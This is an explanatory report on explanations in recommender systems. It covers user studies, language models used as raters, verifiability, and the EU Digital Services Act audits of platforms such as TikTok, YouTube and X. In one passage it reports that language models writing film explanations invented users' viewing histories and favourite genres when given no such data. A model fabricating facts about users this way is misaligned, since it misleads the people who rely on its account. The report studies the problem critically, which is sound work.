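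People found the empty and informative explanations equally satisfying, but in the test, those who had read informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones. They also earned larger bonuses than people given empty explanations or none. Empty explanations were no better than no explanation. The advantage of informative explanations was modest, since the type of explanation accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in errors.

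A faithful explanation can count against a system if the true reason looks odd. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image-recognition experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People can also make the opposite error. In Yao and colleagues' film study, matching genres reassured people about a recommender that had no genre data. A company that tested its explanations only by asking customers would have an incentive to replace strange but true reasons with familiar ones.

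### Explanations of wrong advice

Extra trust does harm mainly when the advice is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people using advice that was sometimes wrong. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test.

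An AI system advised the participants. The researchers chose examples on which it was about as accurate as people, at 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

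People working alone were right on 82 per cent of the beer reviews. With the system's answer and confidence they reached 89 per cent, which was better than either the people or the system alone. Adding an explanation of the answer made no significant difference, with accuracy at 88 per cent.

That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had prepared an argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. These arguments could not have been faithful to the system, since it had played no part in producing them, but people still found them persuasive.

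The book reviews were an exception, because when the system was wrong, people were more accurate with an explanation than without one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right. Someone who follows a shop's recommendation may never find out whether another product would have suited them better.

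The researchers also showed people evidence for both answers when the system was unsure. This made people less likely to follow the system but did not significantly improve their accuracy, even when a person had picked out the evidence. Yet 70 per cent of people judging beer reviews with the hand-picked evidence found the system's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

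### Ratings from people and language models

Testing explanations on people is slow, so developers increasingly ask language models to rate the explanations instead. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, published in September 2026, compared ratings from 14 models with those from 216 people.

The researchers used a film recommender that finds each film by following a path through a graph, for example from a film the user has watched, through its genre, to another film. They had one language model explain 989 of these recommendations in 18 ways. The versions differed in whether the model received the user's viewing history, a description of the recommender along with the path it followed, a description of the reader's expertise, and an instruction to make the system more transparent.

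Some versions left out both the history and the path, so the model had no information about what the user liked or why the recommender had picked the film. It often invented a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models.

All 14 models rated every version from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the explanation was satisfying and whether it made them want to see the film. People rated a sample from five versions, with these average results:

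| What the writing model received, besides the film's title | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to write for a non-expert and increase transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same instructions and the viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| An instruction to write for a non-expert and the viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

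People gave the highest ratings to explanations whose claims about the user or the system had no factual basis. They gave the lowest ratings to the only version based on how the recommender had found the film, and so did the models.

Length may explain part of this. The path-based explanations were single sentences averaging 28 words, and both people and models tended to prefer longer explanations. The differences between the other four versions are also small. But nothing in the results suggests that readers rated explanations lower for containing invented details. Of the six qualities people rated, the average was highest for whether the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations.

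In the table, people and models put 7 of the 10 pairs of versions in the same order. Four of those seven pairs include the unpopular path-based version. People and models agree on three of the other six pairs, which is no better than chance. Agreement between individual people was also very low, at 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model closest to the human ratings, a version of Grok, reached 0.45. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

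A developer could reasonably use a large model to discard unpopular explanations before a study with people, but it would be a mistake to use one to certify that explanations are faithful. The raters saw three films from a user's history, the recommended film and the explanation, but not the path or the recommender's calculations. No judge could have determined from this information what had produced the recommendation.

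Changing only the explanation also changed the models' ratings of the recommendation itself. DeepSeek's average rating of the recommendation's quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11, depending on the version of the explanation.

High ratings from a language model do not show that an explanation is useful, either. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations of electricity forecasts for one household. In earlier work, language models had rated such explanations between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5. The researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to use the explanations in five tasks. In one, the models estimated how inaccurate each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. The models chose correctly 41.7 per cent of the time when given SHAP values and figures for the forecasting model's past accuracy, and 39.2 per cent when also given a written explanation.

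The explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy in any of the tasks. In one task, they appeared to make the judges less likely to detect that abnormal input had made a forecast unreliable. But the judges were language models, so the results may not apply to people. The first task may also have been too hard to reveal any benefit. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48 per cent of the time, more often than the models were with any combination of information.

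### Reasons that contradict the reader's tastes

The participants in the film study judged recommendations for someone else. People might be better at spotting false claims about themselves. A viewer who has never watched a western would probably object to "because you love westerns".

They may also notice a subtler error, in which the explanation describes the item accurately but gives this user a poor reason to choose it. *Beyond Factual Correctness* gives the example of someone who watches warm, comforting films. A service recommends a prison drama with themes of hope and redemption, but the reason it gives is the film's realistic depiction of suffering, which this viewer usually avoids.

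The researchers measured how often explanations mentioned features that were inconsistent with the user's preferences. They counted a feature as inconsistent if the user had not praised it, or anything similar enough, in past reviews. One existing system, G-Refer, bases its explanations on retrieved facts. In its explanations of book recommendations, only 11 per cent of the features were false, but 46 per cent were inconsistent with the reader's preferences. The researchers' own system, PURE, selects evidence that fits the user before writing the explanation, and reduced the share of inconsistent features to 17 per cent.

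These percentages depend on a computer's estimate of what people like, so a new interest could be wrongly counted as an inconsistency. To check the measure, 15 graduate students read summaries of users' past reviews and chose which of two explanations suited each user better. The majority choice matched the measure for 75 per cent of film recommendations, 80 per cent of books and 84 per cent of Yelp businesses. Outsiders can therefore often see the problem, and users presumably know their own tastes better than outsiders do.

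A viewer who notices the mismatch still can't tell what caused it. The service may have chosen the prison drama for its hopeful themes and then explained the choice badly. Or the explanation may be faithful, and the service may have wrongly concluded that the viewer enjoys films about suffering. In that case, a more agreeable explanation would hide the mistake, as with the vegetarian and the steakhouse.

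### Checking the advice

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the advice. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Solving the maze to check this could take a long time, but if the system draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, without needing to know how the system found it.

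Highlighting the words that influenced a system's classification of a film review as positive or negative gives the reader much less help in checking it. A review may begin by praising the special effects and end by calling the film terrible. If the system wrongly classifies it as positive and highlights the praise, the reader can see that the praise is there but must still read the rest to find out whether the classification is right.

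Fok and Weld tested their idea against 29 published comparisons. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. New experiments that classified the explanations in advance would be better evidence.

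The potential benefit is large. If people could recognise every correct answer from the system and worked out the rest themselves, their accuracy would be

a + (1 − a) × h,

where a is the system's accuracy and h is theirs. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews this gives 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82, or 97 per cent, compared with the 88 per cent that people achieved with explanations. The calculation assumes that the reviews the system got wrong were no harder than average for people.

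A shopping reason can partly meet this standard. The invented shop that promoted a tent because it had too many in its warehouse told the shopper, "You love hiking, and this tent weighs under two kilos." She knows whether she hikes and can look up the tent's weight in seconds, but she cannot tell whether it is the best tent for her. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a maze with three exits, where a path to one exit does not prove that it is the nearest. The system would have to draw the shortest path to each exit. Likewise, the shop would have to show the weights and prices of competing tents.

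*Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) proposes making shopping explanations easier to check by having a system choose short statements from customer reviews instead of writing a new paragraph. Each statement makes one point about the product, such as "easy to use", and a shopper could compare it with the reviews it came from. Choosing the statements that matter to a particular person is still difficult. When the choice was limited to statements about the product in question, a simple rule based on the user's past reviews matched or beat a specialised model. Statements from reviews also cannot show why the product ranked first.

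The reasons given for recommending a job candidate are harder to verify. A recruiter wants to know whether the candidate will do the job well, but nobody can verify that in advance, even if her CV confirms that she has worked with databases. Fok and Weld acknowledge that such uncertainty limits what any explanation can achieve. The recruiter would also have to read the rejected applications to know whether the system had overlooked someone better.

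Some rejections are easier to check, such as when a job legally requires a nursing licence and the applicant has none. The missing licence is enough to justify the rejection, but it may not have caused it. A model could reject a man, with the missing licence as the stated reason, and accept a woman who also lacks one.

### The case for explanations that are useful but not faithful

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for a single decision. People often solve a problem by intuition and then write an argument for the answer. The argument does not describe how they found the answer, but others can still use it to check the answer. Similarly, a librarian might pick up a novel because it was on the nearest trolley and then explain accurately why a reader would enjoy it.

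This is a good defence of product descriptions and other advice that people can check. It is weaker when the seller chooses which facts to mention. The tent's weight may be correct and relevant, but the shopper also wants to know whether the seams leak. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what a system does well. They also set aside audits and debugging, where people need to know how the system works.

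In *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 regular Facebook users. The users mostly wanted explanations for unfamiliar content and information about how Facebook used their data. They preferred short, non-technical explanations and wanted some control over what they saw. Most had little experience with such explanations, so their answers describe what they expected rather than how they would behave.

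A good description of an unfamiliar post could help someone decide whether to read it, but it could not show them which data Facebook had used or what to change to see fewer such posts. People who used Facebook's "See less" setting for ads had this problem when the explanations gave only their age and country.

Services could separate the two purposes by labelling them differently. The shop could put the tent's weight under "Why this might suit you", where customers could judge whether it was true and useful. Under "Why we put this first", the shop would have to mention the full warehouse, a claim that someone with access to the ranking system could test.

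## What platform audits have checked and what they could check

The Digital Services Act requires the EU's largest online platforms to give outsiders the access needed to test a reason such as "Why we put this first". Independent auditors examine these companies every year, and the companies publish the results. According to the reports so far, auditors have mostly checked whether a platform describes its recommender system and lets users change it. The reports rarely show that anyone compared the description with what the system does.

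### How the yearly audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which must have no conflict of interest. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. For each obligation the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The company can remove confidential material before it publishes the report.

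The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's five techniques for gathering evidence. The last column of this table adds an invented example of each technique applied to the reason "You commented on similar videos".

| Technique | What the auditor does | Possible use |
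|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | Read the rule that selects this reason |
| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Watch an engineer generate reasons for a test account |
| Inquiry | Questions people inside or outside the company | Ask engineers when the reason appears |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Ask a sample of users whether they had commented |
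| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Apply the rule to stored data and compare the result with the reason the user saw |

Re-performance is the audit technique closest to experiments that remove a cited feature and run the model again. But auditors choose which techniques to use for each obligation, and the European Commission's audit rules require only that the evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

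Solarova and colleagues trace these techniques to financial auditing, where a control that works will normally keep working unless someone changes it. But a recommender system may start behaving differently after it retrains on new data.

### The first round

Solarova and colleagues compared the published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. One of the obligations the researchers studied, Article 27(3), requires a platform with several recommender options to let users switch between them easily. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) covers the same obligation on more platforms.

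| Platform | What the auditor reported checking |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Whether users could easily find and change the options |
| TikTok | Whether changing the options altered recommendations, but KPMG lacked the evidence to decide this for the whole period |
| Pinterest | Documents and code, to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
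| Snapchat | Whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems under its own policies |
| X | The auditor planned to test the system directly but lacked the resources |

Chapman considers the YouTube check the most robust, and it is the only one in the table that clearly established a change in what users saw. But EY reported only that the options "influence" the main parameters, not by how much. A setting that replaced one video in fifty would fit that description. Chapman also counts Snapchat's audit among the more thorough ones, but a system could pass a company's approval process and still do little when a user changed a setting.

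EY compared recommendations on YouTube but reported checking only the controls on Facebook and Instagram, so the differences between audits were not simply between firms. Its Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although people use the two services differently.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that platforms seemed to get worse results when their auditors admitted limits to what they could check. KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommender systems, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged such limits. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion, stating that the platform distinguished minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither a method nor an accuracy figure. Meta also received a positive conclusion on the rule against showing minors ads based on profiling. Its auditors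 took "reasonable certainty" about a user's age to mean the age the user had stated.

The pattern comes from only four reports, and only TikTok's contained the admissions. A negative conclusion is also defensible when evidence is missing, because an auditor who cannot establish that a control worked should not certify that it did. The positive conclusions are more troubling because a user or a court reading the public version cannot judge the evidence behind them, though EY may have described it in the confidential version.

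### What counts as a main parameter

Whether a platform has described its "main parameters" accurately depends on what the term means, which the DSA leaves partly open. Chapman found that companies had filled the gap differently:

- TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals".
- Pinterest stayed close to the DSA and used the factors "most significant in determining" recommendations.
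- Snap, which runs Snapchat, used the "primary factors determining output".
- Google and X left the term undefined.

The choice of definition could change the result of an audit. Suppose that watching a video to the end strongly affects a feed and commenting hardly does. Under TikTok's definition, a platform could list "user interactions" as one parameter and pass. Under Snap's, it should probably name watching and leave out commenting. Only the second description would show users how to get different videos.

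Chapman also found little sign in the reports of the data behind the auditors' conclusions. It is unclear from the reports whether the auditors compared the descriptions with the system's inputs, predictions or weights. Without that comparison, an auditor can confirm that a platform has named some parameters but not that they are the most significant ones.

### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and found no negative conclusions on recommender systems in the second round of audits. A year earlier, between 13 and 25 per cent of conclusions were negative, depending on the obligation.

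| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% |
| Give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their importance, Article 27(2) | 75% | 25% |
| Let users choose between options, Article 27(3) | 80% | 20% |
| Offer an option without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% |

For Article 38, auditors reached no conclusion on the remaining 5 per cent.

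According to KPMG, many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weighted and prioritised the parameters. This criticism is useful because users cannot work out which factor matters most from a list without weights. But it concerns only how much the platforms disclosed, so a platform could answer it by adding detail, which the auditor would still need to check for accuracy. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it is not a detached observer of their improvement.

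KPMG reports that every recommender audit included some "substantive" testing, which means examining results directly instead of relying only on the company's internal controls. The second-round audit of X suggests that this can still amount to reading documents. For Article 27(2), BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* says the auditors reached a positive conclusion after asking X about its documentation and reading the section on main parameters to confirm that it contained the most significant criteria and the reasons for their importance.

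The published version of that audit, from which X has removed some details, does not describe any comparison with the ranking code or with actual recommendations. Such a comparison could have shown how far X lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which Bekavac and Mayer could not determine. An auditor could look up the live setting for this reduction and check whether X's description mentions the reduction.

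BDO similarly confirmed that users could reach information about the main parameters directly from an ad, and again reached a positive conclusion. This check is not enough, because an explanation can be easy to open and still be incomplete, as Andreou and colleagues found on Facebook.

The audits' overall opinions are a poor guide to their findings on recommender transparency. BDO's opinion on X was negative only because BDO could not reach conclusions on ten obligations under Commission investigation, none of which came from Article 27. BDO passed X on recommender transparency, but someone who saw only the overall opinion might think X had failed.

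Third-round reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, wrote on 1 December that companies had not yet published all of them. They traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. None of these topics covers the accuracy of explanations. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expected the third round to expand mainly because of new rules on researchers' access to data, the guidelines on minors, and voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation. Later rounds should also cover ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit, which joined the list of very large services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

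### Checking a platform against its own account

Solarova and colleagues warn that an audit can become circular if it relies on explanations from the system being audited. Their example is TikTok's false claim about commenting, which Mousavi and colleagues found on 34 per cent of one account's videos. An auditor testing whether comments influence recommendations might collect 1,000 in-app reasons, find that many cite comments, and conclude that the platform was right to list commenting as a main parameter. But the same faulty template could have produced every reason that cited comments.

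This is a risk, but Solarova and colleagues do not show that KPMG used TikTok's in-app reasons as evidence. An auditor who inspected the code or compared recommendations would avoid the problem.

A platform's control over the definitions creates a second kind of circularity. EY noted in its Facebook audit that many obligations depended on the company's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions. BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. If a platform decides that "main parameters" means broad categories and then publishes a list of broad categories, an auditor who accepts the definition will find that the list complies. The auditor may do everything correctly and still test only whether the platform followed its own definition.

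To check a platform's explanation without circular reasoning, an auditor needs a fact that the explanation did not supply, such as a test account's known history, a stored score, or the result of running the system again.

### What a supplied reason can prove

*Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, 2020) considers how much a careful outsider could learn from the explanations alone. In its analogy, a nightclub's bouncer turns a guest away and blames his shoes, though the real reason may be his race. The guest has seen only one decision and one reason, so he can't tell whether the bouncer is lying, because a club that really banned those shoes would have treated him the same way.

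A person who sends details to a remote model may receive a decision and an explanation. If an honest model could have given both, the person cannot tell from that one answer whether it came from that model or a different one.

Comparing two decisions may be enough to show that an explanation is incomplete. If a club turns away one guest because of his shoes but admits another in the same shoes, the stated rule cannot be the whole rule. Le Merrer and Trédan studied how likely an observer is to find such a contradiction between explanations and concluded that the chance is low in practical settings. Users rarely see other people's results, and they may differ from one another in so many ways that no two cases are comparable.

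Their result still allows users to detect a false reason from a single answer when it contradicts a fact they know. A guest with no hat would know the bouncer's reason was false if the bouncer blamed his hat. Likewise, a user who has never commented can tell that "You commented on similar videos" is false. But a single answer cannot expose a reason that cites a real fact with no influence on the recommendation.

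Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that an explanation may come from someone whose interests conflict with those of the person receiving it. A lender, for example, wants its refusal to stand, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge it. Reasonable explanation methods often give different explanations of the same decision, and nobody has a correct one to compare them with. The lender can therefore choose the method, baseline and settings that suit it without stating anything false, just as the invented marketplace could choose a comparison that hid its sellers' payments. A company can also manipulate explanation software so that its output hides what a model relies on.

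Bordt and colleagues add that access to the model does not make the supplied explanation useful, because an examiner who can run the model could test it directly and would not need the explanation. Without that access, an examiner has little means of verifying the explanation.

The second half of this argument is a little too strong for audits. An auditor with full access still has to decide what to test, and a platform's stated reason is a specific claim that users have seen and may have acted on. Where the law requires the reason to be true, checking it is part of the audit, even if other methods would reveal more about the system. A regulator could also limit a company's freedom to choose by fixing the method and baseline before anyone sees the results. But Bordt and colleagues are right that an auditor should not accept a supplied explanation as evidence about the model just because its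 method is respectable.

### A check with test accounts

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add behavioural tests with automated accounts. In their example, accounts registered to users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 follow the same interests for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts do not see significantly fewer personalised ads, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

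That rule is unsound as it stands, because a good check needs a result with only one reasonable interpretation. A test with few accounts will often find no significant difference even when a real one exists, so a platform could fail because the auditor's sample was too small. An ad may also match an account's interests because it matches the video beside it.

The commenting claim makes such a check possible. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok's explanation feature had disappeared by the time they wrote, but the method would work on any service that cites a user's own actions:

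1. Create accounts that never comment. Let some like, share and follow, and let others only watch.
2. Record every recommendation and the reason displayed with it.
3. Count the reasons that claim the user commented. Each one is false.

Suppose the auditor collects 300 reasons and none of them mentions commenting. The true error rate may still be above zero. If each reason has a probability p of making the false claim, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n reasons is

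(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 reasons the bound is about 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. The auditor could report, "We found no false claims about commenting in 300 reasons, so the rate is probably below 1 per cent." That is much more informative than "positive". Even with a rate below 1 per cent, a platform that displayed 100 million reasons a day could still make almost a million false claims daily.

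A high error rate is far easier to detect than a low one. If 34 per cent of reasons are false, the chance of finding no false claim in ten is 0.66¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. An auditor with one account would probably have discovered the fault on TikTok within a few minutes of scrolling. If the auditor found 6 false claims in 300 reasons, the estimated rate would be 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 per cent.

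If the fault affects some accounts and not others, the reasons are not independent, and 30 reasons from each of ten accounts provide less information than 300 independent observations. In the worst case, the reasons on each account are either all right or all wrong, so the auditor has only ten observations. Finding no errors would show only that fewer than about 26 per cent of accounts have the fault. Sampling more accounts and taking fewer reasons from each would give a better estimate.

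The auditor also needs some accounts that do comment. If those accounts never receive the commenting reason either, the platform may have stopped using it, and the auditor cannot tell whether the platform applies it correctly.

Auditors can use the same design to test reasons that cite searches, shares or follows, with accounts that never take those actions. An auditor who tested five claims on 300 reasons each and wanted 95 per cent confidence that all five bounds hold would need a stricter calculation, which raises each bound from about 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

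The check would not catch a reason that cites a real comment if that comment had no effect on the recommendation. It would also pass "This video is popular in your country". It cannot reveal a cause that the platform never mentions, such as a commercial boost. The result applies only to accounts like the ones tested, during the weeks of the test. Automated accounts are also an imperfect substitute for people. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are technically demanding, use artificial behaviour and have been hard to replicate.

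### What inside access would add

An auditor can combine this check with records that outsiders never see.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether a reason cites something that never happened | Whether a real action affected the result |
| Activity logs | How often real users receive a reason that contradicts their records | Whether the logs are complete, and whether the action mattered |
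| Ranking weights | How much each predicted response counts towards a score | How the user's past actions changed the prediction |
| Before-and-after runs | Whether removing the cited action changes the recommendation | Causes that overlap with the one removed |

With access to the platform's logs, an auditor could skip much of the sampling. It could search for every explanation that cites commenting but was shown to a user with no recorded comments, and count these cases among real users. But this would again rely on the platform's records, which had gaps when Mosnar and colleagues requested them from TikTok. The auditor could first check whether the logs correctly recorded the activity of test accounts, since it knows what those accounts did.

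Weights are easy to misread as showing how much a user's past behavior contributed to a score. Suppose the weight on a predicted comment is 5 and the model predicts a 0.02 chance that a user will comment on a video, which adds 0.10 to the score. If the model would have predicted 0.018 without the user's past comments, those comments account for only 0.01 of that 0.10. They might also have raised other predictions, such as how long the user would watch. The auditor has to run the model without the past comments to find out.

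An auditor could run a before-and-after test on 300 recommendations that a platform had explained by the user's comments, deleting those comments from the input and counting how many of the videos dropped out of the feed. The auditor would also need a comparison, such as deleting the same comments for recommendations that the platform had explained differently. If 20 per cent of videos dropped out in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, the stated reason would carry some information about the cause of the recommendation. If 5 per cent dropped out in both groups, it would carry little or none.

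The main practical obstacle is that an auditor who arrives in July cannot rerun a recommendation from March unless the platform has kept the model, the candidate videos and the rules then in force. Keeping all of them for every recommendation would be expensive. A platform could instead save everything needed to reproduce a small random sample of recommendations each week. This would also have helped KPMG, which had difficulty auditing TikTok because the recommender systems changed during the audit period.

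### The auditors' side

Auditors have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. One is that the law gave them undefined terms and no agreed thresholds. If the law permits a platform's definition of "main parameters", an auditor may have no legal basis for imposing a stricter one. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid standards would also fail, because platforms differ and their systems change.

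The law does not clearly require auditors to test whether the reason shown beside a video is true, although that test would be the most useful to users. Article 27 covers only a platform's general description of its system, so an auditor could treat a false reason as outside its task. That argument is weaker for ads, because Article 26 covers the information given with each ad.

Auditors also have to cover many requirements. BDO reported on 75 for X, from contact points to the protection of minors, and three of them came from Article 27. BDO warns that digital services can change quickly and that different acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results. These warnings are honest, but they make an unqualified "positive" harder to interpret.

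Auditors also do not always get the access they need, although Article 37 entitles them to all relevant data. KPMG could not get enough evidence about the changes at TikTok, and the first auditor of X could not carry out its planned tests. A published list of the data an auditor requested and received would help readers judge whether gaps in an audit were due to missing data or too little work by the auditor.

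The way platforms appoint auditors is harder to defend. As Albert recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to reach negative conclusions on how a platform managed wider risks to society. Among other failings, it found gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender systems affected those risks. X declined to act on the recommendations and then hired BDO, which followed industry guidance not to reach conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. The auditors say the Commission may hold relevant evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

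A platform that dislikes a finding can choose a different auditor the next year, and an auditor who proposes to rerun 300 recommendations has to persuade the platform to pay for the work. X's change of auditor does not prove that it was seeking a gentler one, since the DSA lets companies switch and some other EU rules require them to. A critical auditor can also keep its client. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI judged in two successive audits that Pornhub had failed to protect minors.
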